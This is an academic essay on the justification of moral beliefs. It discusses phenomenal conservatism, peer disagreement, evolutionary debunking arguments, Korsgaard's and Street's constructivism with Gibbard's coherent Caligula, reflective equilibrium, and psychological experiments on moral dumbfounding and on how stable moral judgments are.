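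Phenomenal conservatives hold that if something seems true to a person, she has some justification for believing it unless she has a defeater, so they do not have to answer the sceptic first. Michael Huemer, who proposed this principle in 2001 and later applied it to ethics, argues that people form nearly all their beliefs, including their beliefs about justification, because of how things seem to them. He concludes that if seemings did not justify beliefs, hardly anyone would be justified in believing anything, even a theory that competes with his. A reliabilist can reply that even if a seeming causes a belief, the belief may be justified by the reliable process that produced the seeming.

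On Huemer's view, the seeming, rather than an introspective belief about it, justifies the belief. So if it seems to a woman that suffering is bad, she does not need the premise that her moral seemings are generally true, and she may never have thought about them.

Many critics think that Huemer's principle makes justification too easy to get. In an example from the philosopher Peter Markie, two prospectors look at the same nugget, and it seems to both of them to be gold. One has learned to recognise gold, while the other is a novice to whom it looks like gold because he badly wants it to be. The principle gives the novice some justification too. A factory owner in Sidgwick's day might likewise have found it obvious that twelve hours was a reasonable working day for a child, because shorter hours would have cost him money. Sidgwick had warned that any strong sentiment is apt to turn into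 "the semblance of an intuition".

Huemer can say that the novice has done nothing unreasonable as long as he has no idea that his wishes are affecting how the nugget looks. Once he finds out, he has a defeater and should stop trusting the appearance. This is a fair account of what we can blame people for. But it also implies that Norman the clairvoyant had some justification, if it simply seemed to him that the President was in New York. One could amend the principle so that a seeming justifies a belief only if it has a respectable cause. The novice would then lack justification from the start. But no one could tell by introspection whether her own moral seemings qualify, since wishful seemings can feel just like those with respectable causes.

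### When careful thinkers disagree

In *Self-Evidence and Disagreement in Ethics*, Fanselow (2011) argues that self-evident moral principles cannot end the regress of reasons. He uses David Christensen's example of a disagreement between *peers*, which Fanselow defines as people roughly equal in ability, evidence and desire to find the truth. Two friends who are equally good at arithmetic leave a restaurant and work out in their heads what each person at the table owes. One gets $43 and the other gets $45. Most people think that neither should stay confident until they have checked.

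1. If a person knows that a peer rejects p, she is justified in believing p only if she has a further belief that is a reason for p.
2. Peers reject all the moral principles that philosophers have called self-evident.
3. So anyone who knows this needs a further reason for each of those principles.
4. The further reason must itself be a justified belief, so the regress begins again.

To support step 2, Fanselow points out that many philosophers deny that we must always aim at the general good. Others reject the duties that W. D. Ross thought self-evident, such as an other-things-equal duty not to lie. Russ Shafer-Landau offers safer candidates, including the claim that it is wrong to taunt and threaten the vulnerable. But J. L. Mackie rejected even these, because he held that no moral claim of this kind is true.

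Fanselow concludes that disagreement defeats the justification that understanding these principles would otherwise give, not that the principles fail to be self-evident. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong reaches a similar conclusion from a wider set of facts. Moral questions divide people, involve their interests, and arouse their emotions, and in other fields we would want confirmation before trusting a judgment made under such conditions.

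Step 1 seems too strong, however. Suppose the woman who got $43 learns that her friend had been reading from the wrong bill. She can be confident of her answer again. Her discovery removes her reason for doubt without giving her a new reason to think the answer is $43, and her own calculation justifies her belief, as it did before. Similarly, a person may need a reason to discount a critic of her principle without needing a reason for the principle itself. Mackie argued that moral facts would have to be utterly unlike anything else in the universe. If she finds a mistake in this argument, she can discount his denial, and her belief that suffering is bad can be foundational again.

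This answer works only if she has something to say about each critic that does not assume that her principle is true. It is also harder to identify a peer in ethics than at a restaurant. The friends know from many past dinners that they are right equally often, but nobody can compile such a record for moral judgment without already knowing which judgments are right. Fanselow accepts that moral judgment takes sensitivity as well as intelligence, so nobody has to suspend judgment about the status of women because a clever man demeans them. But if a person treated every disagreement about first principles as proof of insensitivity, no disagreement could ever count against her. Fanselow thinks that the philosophers he cites reject these principles for theoretical reasons and not because they are insensitive. That is plausible, but it also means that they may find suffering as bad as anyone else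 does. (Experiments also suggest that the order in which philosophers read a set of cases can affect their verdicts.)

Fanselow turns to coherentism. In a web of beliefs, every belief has others to support it, so the demand for a further reason is easy to meet. But a peer may have an equally coherent web that supports the opposite principle, and people with repugnant values can be coherent too. Sidgwick's readers disagree about which method he used. According to Skelton (2010), in *Henry Sidgwick's Moral Epistemology*, John Rawls thought Sidgwick justified utilitarianism by how well it fits with the rest of our considered moral views, while Peter Singer thought he relied on self-evident axioms.

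### Evidence about the world or about ourselves

Gilbert Harman raised a different doubt in 1977, which would apply even if everyone agreed. A physicist sees a vapour trail in a cloud chamber and thinks, "There goes a proton." The best explanation of why she thinks so includes a proton. Someone else sees children setting fire to a cat and immediately thinks that this is wrong. According to Harman, to explain this thought we need only mention the observer's psychology and upbringing, without assuming that the act really is wrong.

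Harman concludes that moral intuitions are evidence about the people who have them, not about morality. On this view, introspection gives a person some good evidence, but only about herself. *Against Explanationist Skepticism Regarding Philosophical Intuitions* (Pust 2001) reconstructs the argument this way.

1. Apart from beliefs about which judgments she makes, a person is justified in believing only what is part of the best explanation of her making them.
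2. Moral propositions are not part of that explanation.
3. So she is not justified in believing any moral proposition.

Nicholas Sturgeon rejected the second premise. If the children had not been doing something wrong, he argued, they would have been doing something else, such as feeding the cat, and the observer would not have thought it wrong. So the wrongness does help explain her judgment. Pust answers that this changes the example. We need to know whether she would still have condemned setting fire to the cat if doing so had not been wrong. If basic moral truths are necessary, that question is hard to make sense of.

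Pust attacks the first premise instead. The premise is itself a claim about when beliefs are justified, and a psychologist could explain why Harman accepts it without assuming that it is true. So it is no more part of the best explanation of anyone's judgments than moral propositions are, and by its own standard nobody is justified in believing it. Nor can Harman support it by saying that it is intuitively plausible or fits our intuitions about particular beliefs, because if the premise is true, intuitions do not count as evidence in that way.

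A sceptic might say that she does not believe the premise and uses it only against people who trust their intuitions. Pust replies that those people do not find the premise intuitive, since it implies that many of the beliefs that seem to them best justified are unjustified.

This reply defeats the general argument, but it does not prove the premise false, as Pust acknowledges, and it does not vindicate moral intuitions. A narrower scepticism about ethics remains possible if the sceptic can identify a flaw in moral intuitions that does not equally affect intuitions about justification. Several philosophers have thought that the evolutionary origin of moral intuitions is such a flaw.

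### Evolution and impartial benevolence

In 2006 Sharon Street argued that natural selection has strongly influenced what humans value. Our ancestors were more likely to leave descendants if they cared for their children, returned favours and avoided injury, so it is not surprising that most of us think we have reason to do these things. Street uses this argument to pose a dilemma for moral realists, who hold that moral truths do not depend on anyone's attitudes.

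Realists can say that natural selection had nothing to do with moral truths, but then it would be a remarkable coincidence if it had pushed us towards them. Or they can say that our ancestors survived because they could detect moral truths. But biologists don't need to suppose that parents detected anything to explain why those who cared for their children left more descendants. Street rejects realism without concluding that nothing is valuable. She holds that what is valuable depends on what people value.

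Sidgwick had considered arguments from origins long before. He pointed out that every belief has causes, including the beliefs those arguments rely on. If people could trust a belief only after proving that its causes tend to produce true beliefs, they would have to prove the same about the premises of that proof, and so on without end. He therefore put the burden on the critic to show that the causes tend to produce mistaken beliefs.

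That is a good answer to anyone who dismisses a belief merely because it has a history. But Sidgwick demands too much of the critic. Someone who picks answers on a test by tossing a coin should not trust them, even though the coin has no tendency to land on false answers. Street can make her case by showing that natural selection likewise shaped our moral beliefs regardless of whether they were true.

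In 2012 Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer argued that the axiom of benevolence escapes this challenge. Natural selection can explain why people favour themselves, their relatives and those who may help them in return. It seems unable to explain the belief that a stranger's good matters as much as one's own, since acting on this belief would have left our ancestors with fewer descendants. De Lazari-Radek and Singer suggest that people arrived at this belief by reason. The ability to reason helped our ancestors survive, but it also lets people grasp things that have no survival value, such as higher mathematics.

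They also use evolution to settle the conflict between egoism and benevolence, which Sidgwick could not resolve. We would expect natural selection to make egoism attractive whether or not it is true. If this gives us a reason to distrust the intuition behind egoism but not the one behind benevolence, we should favor benevolence. In effect, they add to Sidgwick's conditions the requirement that the intuition has no plausible explanation as the product of a process that does not track truth. A person cannot check this by introspection either.

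Guy Kahane objected in 2014 that the argument proves too much. Benevolence is a rule for distributing concern, and applying it requires knowing what is good or bad for people. The belief that pain is bad has an obvious evolutionary explanation, because animals indifferent to injury were less likely to survive. If that explanation discredits the belief, an impartial person has no reason to prevent a stranger's pain. De Lazari-Radek and Singer can reply that people know pain is bad from feeling it, not from an inherited opinion. But this again relies on how pain seems to the person who has it, which natural selection also shaped.

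Explaining how selfish feelings evolved does not remove Sidgwick's own reason for taking egoism seriously, either. He relied on the distinction between one individual and another, not only on people's strong feelings about their own happiness. An egoist who learns why she is selfish can still ask why that distinction should make no difference to her ultimate aim.

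## Korsgaard's test of reflection and the coherent Caligula

An egoist might discover what is wrong with her ultimate aim by considering what it takes to have any aim at all. The American philosopher Christine Korsgaard (1992) builds an argument of this kind on Kant's ethics in *The Sources of Normativity*, a set of lectures that she expanded into a book in 1996. She complains that philosophers who rely on a self-evident axiom end the regress of reasons "by fiat", and she does not look for one herself. Suppose that a woman must either die or do something wrong, and asks whether morality can really demand her life. Telling her that she simply must refuse to do wrong does not help, because she has come to doubt that.

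### From reflection to one's own humanity

Korsgaard relies on people's ability to notice a desire and ask whether to act on it. A man who wants revenge can stop and wonder whether his desire is a reason to take it, while a dog that wants a bone goes after it. This ability is more modest than certain knowledge of one's own mind, which Korsgaard does not think introspection provides.

1. Someone who reflects on a desire cannot act on it until she has decided that it is a reason to act.
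2. A desire is a reason if she can endorse acting on it after reflection.
3. To endorse it she needs a principle. Since she is free, she must give herself this principle and not take it from outside.
4. The principle she adopts depends on her *practical identity*, the description under which she values herself and finds her life worth living. She may think of herself as a mother, for example, or a psychiatrist.
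5. She could give up any one of these identities, but without any she would have no reasons and could not act.
6. She needs some identity of this kind because she is human. If she takes her particular identities to matter, she must also take it to matter that a human being can live by them.
7. So, to act for any reason at all, she must value her own humanity.

Steps 1 to 5 are compatible with many ways of life. An egoist has a practical identity, as the steward of her own interests, and so does someone who treats each passing desire as a reason. Only the last two steps are supposed to apply to everyone.

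The argument is meant to end the regress from the agent's own point of view. A psychiatrist who asks why she should keep her patients' secrets can step back from her profession and consider whether to leave it. If she asks why she should value her humanity, she cannot step back in the same way, because she is looking for a reason, and by step 7 she can have reasons only if she already values it. Aristotle's opponent similarly needed the law of non-contradiction to say anything against it. Korsgaard also avoids Kornblith's regress of beliefs about beliefs. In her view, being a reason *consists in* surviving reflection, so the psychiatrist does not need a further belief that her reflection has tracked an independent fact.

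A sceptic will ask whether this makes humanity valuable or only shows that people must treat it as valuable. Korsgaard draws the stronger conclusion, but that conclusion depends on her account of what reasons are. At one point she also states the argument conditionally, saying that if there are any reasons for action, humanity must be valued for its own sake. A sceptic who thinks that people just cannot help acting as if they had reasons could accept this conditional claim and remain a sceptic.

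Step 6 is also doubtful. One thing can make another worth having without being worth having itself. Thirst makes a glass of water worth drinking, but nobody concludes that thirst is good. Korsgaard could answer that thirst gives people a reason to drink only because they endorse satisfying it, so the water's value depends on them and not on the thirst. That answer is reasonable if all value comes from endorsement, but her opponents deny that it does.

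### Other people's reasons

A torturer could value his own humanity and go on torturing. Korsgaard thinks an appeal to consistency is not enough to stop him. If his humanity turns his desires into reasons, consistency requires him to admit that his victim's humanity does the same for the victim's desires. But these are reasons *for the victim*, and he need not share them. Even if the appeal to consistency worked, it would show only that he owed it to himself to treat the victim well, not that he owed it to the victim.

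Korsgaard draws on Ludwig Wittgenstein's argument against a private language. Suppose someone names a sensation "S", and only her inclination to say "S" determines whether a sensation is S. She can never misapply the word, so it has no meaning. Korsgaard argues that reasons, like meanings, must be shareable. If I call a man's name in the street, I give him a reason to stop. He may walk on, but he will probably feel that he should tell me he is late. Similarly, a victim can ask his tormentor, "How would you like it if someone did that to you?" The tormentor realises that he would resent it and would think the other person obliged to stop. He would think so because he is a person, and his victim is a person too.

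Korsgaard extends this to animals, whose cries, like human speech, are not mere noise. But she does not regard "Suffering is bad" as a first principle. A starving animal's reason to eat is that it will otherwise die. Its pain is a way of perceiving that it has a reason to change its condition, and is not itself the reason.

### Caligula examines his values

Gibbard (1999) discusses Korsgaard's lectures in *Morality as consistency in living* and gives her a hard case. His Caligula, named after the notoriously cruel Roman emperor, aims at other people's suffering. He makes no logical mistakes and has no false beliefs about the facts, including how much torture hurts.

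Suppose this Caligula wants to torture a prisoner and asks whether his desire is a reason to do it. He finds that the desire rests on no false belief and fits everything else he wants. He thinks of himself as a master of other people's pain, and would despise himself if he let the prisoner go. Pressed further, he may agree that he values his own humanity, but he finds no objection in himself to the torture.

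By Korsgaard's argument, Caligula has overlooked something. When his prisoner asks how he would like being tortured, Caligula understands the question, so he has to recognise that they are both persons. But he can grant this and reply that he would hate it and would fight back, without thinking that his torturer had any reason to stop. Similarly, a goalkeeper badly wants the striker to miss but does not think the striker has a reason to. Understanding someone's words does not oblige Caligula to share their reasons either. An officer who intercepts an enemy order may understand it perfectly and have no reason to obey it.

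Korsgaard anticipates the complaint that she has only described how hard people find it to ignore one another. She answers that a man who would resent being tormented already believes that others have an obligation to stop. This is a strong reply to most cruel people, who complain when someone mistreats them. But Gibbard's Caligula need not feel this resentment, and Korsgaard has to show that anyone who reasons must feel it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* calls the Kantian approach the most ambitious form of constructivism because it makes moral obligations binding on all rational beings. The approach therefore fails if even one coherent Caligula is possible.

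### Pain on a future Tuesday

In 1984 the British philosopher Derek Parfit described a man whose strange values harm only himself. The man cares about his future like anyone else, except that he is indifferent to pain and pleasure on future Tuesdays. He would rather have an agonising operation next Tuesday than a mildly painful one on Wednesday. He knows that the Tuesday operation will hurt more, that he is the one who will feel it, and that the names of the days are a convention. When Tuesday comes, he minds the pain as much as anybody would.

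If the man examines his values, he finds that he cares about his own future in general, but not about future Tuesdays. Asked why he prefers the agony, he can only say that it will be on a Tuesday. Parfit thinks that this is no reason and that the preference is irrational. Yet the man applies his rule consistently every week and does not contradict himself.

Korsgaard has a better objection to the man who is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays than to Caligula. She holds that the self that acts cannot exist only for a moment, so a principle a person gives himself must govern him over time. This man books the operation on Monday and bitterly regrets it at midnight, when Tuesday begins. Sharon Street says that his earlier and later selves are in effect at war. The objection would not apply if he were just as indifferent to the pain during Tuesdays.

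In a 2009 paper, Street imagines someone like that and calls him Indy. Every Tuesday, Indy becomes detached from his pain, much as a Buddhist monk might on hot coals. If he were locked in a dungeon without a calendar, he could tell that it was Tuesday because he had stopped minding his pain. Street thinks he seems less irrational once we imagine him in detail. Korsgaard's account of pain fits this well, since she observes that pain is less horrible when one can stop fighting it.

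But *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) makes Indy harder to defend by giving him a choice between intense suffering on a Tuesday and moderate suffering on a Wednesday. If he chooses Tuesday, someone will first trick him into thinking it is Wednesday, so that he will not become detached. If he chooses Wednesday, he cares about suffering on Tuesdays after all, and had merely been lucky enough not to suffer then. If he chooses Tuesday, he seems as irrational as Parfit's man. One could object that the trick might not work on Indy, because his detachment does not depend on what day he thinks it is. But we can offer the same choice to a man whose indifference does depend on the date, as Parfit's example requires.

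### Reasons that depend on the reasoner

Street does not argue that either man is inconsistent. Under the theory she calls Humean constructivism, a person has a reason to do something if the judgment that she has this reason survives scrutiny from the standpoint of her other values, given the facts. People can still be wrong about their reasons. In an example from *Two Accounts of Moral Objectivity* (Hopster 2017), Laura orders bluefin tuna without knowing that the species is endangered. She cares about endangered species, so she is mistaken by her own standards. Caligula has made no such mistake, and Street accepts that he has reason to torture people.

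On this theory, examining one's own values bears directly on which reasons one has, because valuing something comes much closer to having reason to pursue it. A woman who finds on full reflection that she cares about suffering has reason to relieve it, but she has not learned that Caligula has any reason to do so.

Street can soften this result. Other people still have good reason to stop Caligula, and the historical emperor was probably wrong by his own standards, since real tyrants are seldom well informed, imaginative and consistent. Street thinks that a fully coherent Caligula would resemble "an interesting visitor from another planet". Hopster adds that people may not have reliable intuitions about such a creature. He cites experiments in which people were less inclined to say that one side in a moral disagreement must be mistaken when one of the parties was an extraterrestrial. He also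 suggests that we might not count such a creature as a moral agent, but that would not give Caligula a reason to stop torturing people.

A change of heart is another difficult case. Suppose a former member of the Ku Klux Klan thinks he was wrong to despise black people. If Street is right, he was wrong only if his old values, combined with the facts, already gave him reason to change. Hopster replies that they may well have done so, and that if they did not, it would be peculiar for him to criticise his former self. Yet many converts do criticise their former selves, and they think they were wrong, not just confused about what they valued.

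Street says that she relies only on what it is to value something, not on assumptions about what is worth valuing. For example, nobody can clearly judge that she has conclusive reason to get to Rome at once, know that she must fly to get there, and judge that she has no reason at all to board a plane. *Applications in Metaethics* (2013), a seminar handout, grants something like this but argues that her theory makes a further assumption. Suppose Ann judges that *Ben* has conclusive reason to go to Rome. By Ann's standards he has a reason to board a plane, but he may have no such reason, because Ann may be wrong about him. So Street needs an extra premise to get from what follows by a person's own standards to what that person really has reason to do, even when people are judging their own case. Caligula's critics reject that premise.

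The theory also needs a way to settle conflicts between values. In another example from *Applications in Metaethics*, Beth thinks she has conclusive reason to eat a bowl of chili and conclusive reason to live a long and healthy life. She does not know that the chili contains peanuts, which would kill her. Street says that the deeper value takes priority, where depth depends on how strongly Beth holds the value and how central it is to her other values. This gives the right answer about the chili, but in less obvious conflicts a person may not be able to tell by introspection which of her values is deeper.

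### Reasons that do not depend on anyone's attitudes

Parfit (2017) thinks both men are mistaken. In *Responses*, he says that what agony is like gives people a reason to avoid it, whatever they want. He compares the most basic truths about reasons to those of mathematics, which are necessary and do not require any strange objects in the world. So the prisoner's agony gives Caligula a reason to stop even if nothing in his mind reveals it.

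Most people would like to be able to say this, and it keeps "Suffering is bad" true for everyone. But Caligula cannot discover his mistake by checking his values for consistency, and someone who shares Korsgaard's worry will say that Parfit has only insisted that the reason exists. Parfit can rightly answer that a claim may be true even if it will not persuade everybody, but he still needs some ground for thinking that he, and not Caligula, has recognised the truth.

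Street compares someone with a coherent set of values to the holder of a lottery ticket. There are countless such sets, and if the truth about reasons is independent of all of them, having the correct one would be remarkable luck. The comparison assumes that each set is about equally likely to be correct. In a real lottery, we have grounds for assigning equal odds because we know how the organisers draw the numbers. Nothing obviously requires us to give Caligula's values the same odds as our own. But to give them lower odds, we have to rely on our own moral judgment, and Caligula would rely on his to give our values lower odds.

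### Reflective equilibrium

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls described a method for people who have only their own judgments to start from. Suppose a woman believes that only human suffering matters, but also judges that it was cruel to leave a lame horse untreated. She trusts the second judgment more, so she widens her principle to cover all suffering equally. Then she notices that she sees nothing wrong with setting mousetraps. She may decide that mousetraps are wrong or amend the principle again. When her principles and her judgments about cases fit together and she no longer wants to change either, she has reached *reflective equilibrium*. In a more demanding version, she also considers rival principles and the arguments for them. Nelson Goodman had described how rules of inference are justified in much the same way in the 1950s.

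The method needs no first principles that are immune to revision, and it can correct many judgments. But it can correct them only by appeal to other judgments. Caligula could start from his delight in the prisoner's screams, notice an occasional twinge of pity, and discard the pity because it does not fit.

A little arithmetic shows why agreement among judgments is worth only as much as the judgments themselves. Suppose that two judgments answer the same yes-or-no question, that each has a chance *p* of being right, and that neither influences the other. If they agree, the chance that they are both right is

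*p*² / (*p*² + (1 − *p*)²).

If two judgments agree, the chance that they are right rises to about 69 per cent when *p* is 60 per cent, stays the same when *p* is 50 per cent, and falls to about 31 per cent when *p* is 40 per cent. In the last case, agreement from a third judgment of the same quality lowers the chance to about 23 per cent. A person's moral judgments also influence one another, since they come from the same upbringing and temperament, so even reliable ones support each other less than these figures suggest.

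Rawls started from *considered* judgments, which people make confidently and calmly, without being frightened or standing to gain. This would exclude the factory owner who found a twelve-hour day for children obviously reasonable, but not a calm and confident Caligula. Taking pleasure in the screams might count as standing to gain, but we could imagine a Caligula who pursues suffering on principle and doesn't enjoy it. Adding that a competent judge is never cruel would assume the answer to the question in dispute. Rawls left open whether everyone who used the method would reach the same equilibrium.

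## Experiments on moral judgments and the reasons given for them

Anyone who uses Rawls's method has to know which principles her judgments rest on and hold them steadily enough to compare them with cases. Psychologists have tested how well people do both. Their best-known experiment uses a case in which people seem to run out of principles to support their judgment.

### Julie and Mark

The psychologist Jonathan Haidt and his colleagues designed a story about incest so that nobody in it comes to harm. Julie and Mark, a brother and sister, are travelling in France during a college vacation. One night they decide to have sex. They use two kinds of contraception, enjoy it, and decide not to do it again. They tell nobody, and the secret makes them feel closer.

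In *Moral dumbfounding*, Björklund, Haidt and Murphy (2000) interviewed about thirty students at the University of Virginia. When a student condemned Julie and Mark, the interviewer argued back. If the student mentioned inbreeding, for example, the interviewer could point to the contraception. The share of students who thought what the pair did was OK rose from 20 per cent at the start to 32 per cent by the end, a difference of about four people. Many of the others said they couldn't explain why it was wrong but just knew it was. The researchers called this "moral dumbfounding", which they defined as the stubborn and puzzled maintenance of a moral judgment without supporting reasons.

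Haidt took the result to support Hume's view that moral judgments come from feeling. In Haidt's account, people feel sudden revulsion, judge that the act is wrong, and only then look for reasons. The interviews were limited evidence for such a broad claim, and for years they were almost the only direct evidence of dumbfounding.

### Disbelief, norms and risk

Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, suspected that most people did not believe the story. They asked 24 students to rate parts of it from 0 (not believable at all) to 100. On average, the students gave 83 to the claim that the pair would keep their secret, but only 25 to the claim that sex would not damage the relationship, and 20 to the claim that it would have no bad consequences for the pair or those close to them.

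Royzman and colleagues then ran a version of the original interview with 28 students, of whom 21 condemned the pair. Nobody changed their verdict after hearing the counterargument. Although 15 of the 21 seemed dumbfounded, saying at some point that they had no strong reason but just felt it was wrong, all 21 also said that they could not believe the act would have no bad consequences. The researchers pointed out to 17 students that this was inconsistent with withdrawing their reasons about harm, and all 17 agreed that they should not have withdrawn them. Most said they had felt pressed to, or had thought they were supposed to answer as if no harm could occur.

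In a third study, Royzman and colleagues used a stricter test. They counted a student as lacking reasons only if she accepted both that Julie and Mark had done no harm and that breaking a moral norm for fun is wrong only when it harms someone. Fourteen of the 53 students met both conditions, and four of these had condemned the pair. In interviews, one of the four changed her verdict, another gave up the principle about harm, and a third said he had only meant that society disapproves. This left one dumbfounded student out of 53, which the researchers note is not significantly more than none. But one genuine case is enough to show that dumbfounding happens, and with so small a sample the true rate could be as high as about 10 per cent.

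Other psychologists have proposed that people could condemn the act for its risk, even if they believed every word of the story. A drunk driver who gets home safely has harmed nobody, but most people still condemn him for the risk he took. Julie and Mark also could not know in advance that things would turn out well. In an online experiment, 238 Americans were given a version of the story in which the pair were first cousins. Those who thought harm more likely also judged the act more wrong, with a correlation of 0.64.

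This correlation could also arise because people who already condemn an act may go looking for dangers in it. The researchers therefore had some people read about three ways the cousins' night could have ended badly, such as a pregnancy, while others read about three harmless differences, such as a trip to Switzerland. On a seven-point scale of wrongness, the first group gave an average rating of 5.04 and the second 4.57, so thinking about risk makes some difference to the judgment. But risk may not have been what most people were condemning, because those who had read only about Switzerland also judged the act fairly wrong.

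### Endorsing a reason and judging because of it

In *Reasons or Rationalisations* (2020), McHugh, McGann and colleagues argue that Royzman's test treated too many people as having reasons. In their example, Pat turns down a swim because it is too much effort. His friend remarks that a surfing competition will have made the place crowded anyway, and Pat says, "Yeah, exactly!" He has endorsed a good reason for staying at home, but it isn't why he stayed. Similarly, a student who agrees, when asked, that the relationship might suffer may not have condemned the pair for that reason.

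Three online studies repeated the story of Julie and Mark, presented arguments against the usual objections and offered participants three answers: there was nothing wrong, it was wrong and they could give a reason, or it was wrong but they could not think of a reason. The last answer counted as dumbfounding. The studies then used two rules to exclude participants who had a reason. Under Royzman's rule, endorsing a principle about harm or norms counted as having a reason. Under the stricter rule, a participant must also have mentioned the principle in her own words beforehand. In the second and third studies, she must also have applied any principle about harm consistently, including to boxing and contact sports.

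| Participants | Chose "wrong, but no reason" | Dumbfounded among those left by Royzman's rule | Dumbfounded among those left by the stricter rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | 20 | 0 of 14 | 8 of 52 |
| 111 | 21 | 2 of 20 | 10 of 73 |
| 502 | 88 | 9 of 84 | 69 of 345 |

The best argument for the stricter rule is that endorsing a principle is evidently a poor sign that someone judges by it. In the largest study, 125 participants said there was nothing wrong with what Julie and Mark did, yet 66 of them had endorsed one of the principles that were supposed to explain why people condemn it.

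The boxing test is less convincing. Only one of the 111 people in the second study stated, endorsed and consistently applied the principle about harm. But someone can object to siblings risking their relationship without objecting to boxers risking injury. McHugh and colleagues allow that people may have narrower principles about particular kinds of harm. A person may also be moved by a reason that she lacks access to and so cannot put into words.

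McHugh, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Just wrong?*, used the method outside the West. They presented several stories and counted how many people gave the "no reason" answer at least once.

- In China, 21 of 42 students did so over four stories. Another 123 students read only about a researcher who takes home and eats part of a corpse, and 38 per cent of them gave that answer.
- In India, 89 of 181 people did so.
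- In a sample of 253 people, mainly from the Middle East and North Africa, 99 did so. To avoid giving offence, the researchers had replaced the siblings and the corpse with a broken promise to a dying mother and a family who eat their dead dog.

The participants were mostly students or graduates, so they do not represent their countries. The rates for single stories were also lower; 18 per cent of the Indian participants, for example, were dumbfounded by the story of Julie and Mark. Still, these results make it hard to argue that dumbfounding is peculiar to a few American undergraduates.

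They also raise a doubt about what the "no reason" answer means. In the Indian and the mainly Middle Eastern samples, the story that most often produced it was about someone who pushes a man off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley from killing five others. The man's death is a strong reason to condemn the act, so people who said they could not think of a reason may have meant that they could not answer the argument that pushing him saves five people.

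Haidt's theory also predicts more dumbfounding about harmless taboos than about cases with victims. University lecture notes also titled *Moral Dumbfounding* object that Royzman's team never tested this prediction. McHugh and colleagues compared the two types of story in China and India and found no significant difference in dumbfounding. So people in different countries sometimes maintain a verdict after their arguments have failed, but it is much less clear that disgust is the cause.

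### Principles that people use but cannot state

Nobody knows which principle, if any, leads people to condemn Julie and Mark, so it is hard to tell whether people's explanations are correct. *The Role of Conscious Reasoning and Intuition in Moral Judgment* (Cushman, Young and Hauser, 2006) avoided this problem by having participants compare pairs of cases that differ in only one respect. In one case, Evan pulls a lever that drops a man in front of a runaway boxcar, so that the man's body slows it and saves five people.

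- *Action*: Jeff does not drop the man but lets him fall, by failing to pull a lever that would prevent it. The principle is that causing harm is worse than allowing it.
- *Intention*: Dennis diverts the boxcar onto a side track, and his lever also happens to drop a man there. The principle is that harm intended as a means is worse than harm foreseen as a side effect.
- *Contact*: Frank pushes the man off the bridge with his own hands. The principle is that harming someone by touching them is worse than harming them without touching them.

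The 332 online participants rated how permissible each act was. Their average ratings differed in the expected direction in all 18 pairs, and significantly in 17. The researchers then showed people both cases of a pair side by side, reminded them which they had judged more permissible, and asked why. The researchers marked the 526 usable answers generously, counting an answer as sufficient if it mentioned any factual difference that could account for the person's ratings.

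By this standard, people gave a sufficient answer 81 per cent of the time for action, 60 per cent for contact and only 32 per cent for intention. In 22 per cent of the answers about intention, they said they were unsure how to justify their ratings, and in 17 per cent they denied any moral difference between the cases. Some people identified the contact principle but rejected it. One participant wrote of having been "fooled" by the feeling that pulling was more passive than pushing.

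The three principles differed in how often people could explain their ratings, even after the researchers allowed for the size of the rating differences within pairs. This adjustment matters because the average difference was no more than 0.3 points on a seven-point scale in four of the six intention pairs, so some participants may have rated one case lower by chance and had nothing to explain.

The high figure for the action principle is harder to interpret, as Cushman and colleagues acknowledge. Participants had both texts in front of them and could have worked out the principle then, whether or not they had used it before. The method is therefore better at showing that people lack access to a principle than at showing that they have it. The results also suggest a limit to the self-examination that Fries and Nelson recommended. Most participants could not find the intention principle by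 considering two of their own judgments, although philosophers have long known it as the doctrine of double effect and reached it by comparing cases of this kind.

### Reversed statements and reordered cases

A person who knows exactly which principles she accepts today might still change them tomorrow. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) tested how firmly people hold their principles by adapting the trick they had used with photographs. They asked 160 people in a park to rate, from 1 to 9, their agreement with twelve moral statements. About half rated general principles, and the rest rated statements about current issues in Sweden, such as government surveillance of e-mail.

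The questionnaire was on a clipboard, and a paper slip on its first page covered a second version of some statements. When a participant folded the page back, the slip stuck to the board and came off, revealing the second version. Two of the statements she then read aloud were the opposite of those she had rated, but her ratings were unchanged. If she had agreed that an action can be permissible even if it might harm the innocent, she now appeared to have agreed that it was not permissible. The experimenter asked her to explain her view.

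Participants noticed 34 per cent of the reversals of general principles at once, and 44 per cent counting those they later claimed to have suspected. For the current issues, the figures were 49 and 50 per cent. Sixty-nine per cent of participants missed at least one of their two reversals, and many argued coherently for the opposite of what they had said a few minutes earlier. Participants noticed more often when their ratings were more extreme, but they still missed 31 per cent of the reversals where they had chosen 1 or 9.

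Some of this has innocent explanations. A person's own mark on a form is normally excellent evidence of what she thinks, and those who noticed a reversal tended to assume that they had misread something. Most of the statements also have good arguments on both sides, so an honest person could argue for either. But participants also accepted the reversed statement as their own opinion. On the other hand, none of the reversed principles was as basic as "Suffering is bad", and probably few participants would have defended "Suffering is good".

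In 2012 Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman found that the order in which people read moral cases affected professional philosophers' judgments about as much as other people's. They gave pairs of cases to philosophers, other academics and people outside universities, and varied the order. In one pair, a person saves five people from a trolley either by pushing a man in front of it or by switching it onto a track where it kills one person. People who read about pushing first tended to judge the two acts more similarly. The order also influenced which general principles the philosophers accepted afterwards, including the doctrine of double effect. Some of them may have adjusted their principles to fit judgments they would not have made in the other order.

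In a second study (2015), Schwitzgebel and Cushman made some participants wait before answering and encouraged them to think about other versions of the case. This did not reduce the effects of order. The effects were also no smaller among philosophers who claimed expertise on the question or said they already had a stable opinion about it. In the park study, people who described their moral convictions as strong were no better at noticing reversals. Feeling settled about moral questions seems to be a poor guide to whether one's answers will stay the same.

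Instability is a reason to doubt one's judgment about a principle, but it does not show that the principle is false, and it may not even show that people are very unreliable. Suppose that 60 per cent of philosophers accept a principle after reading the cases in one order and 45 per cent accept it after reading them in the other. Then at least 15 per cent of them change their answer with the order, and are right in one order and wrong in the other. The group's average accuracy therefore cannot be more than 92.5 per cent, which would still be excellent. The real figure could be far lower, because philosophers who give the same answer in both orders may be wrong both times, and we cannot learn from an experiment on order whether they are.

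### Getting stuck at a first principle

Foundationalists can reply to the research on dumbfounding that Haidt's students may have reached a first principle, namely that sex between siblings is wrong. If justification ends in first principles, a person who reaches one will have no further reason to give. Someone asked why suffering is bad may be just as unable to answer as the students were, and hardly anyone thinks she should give up her belief.

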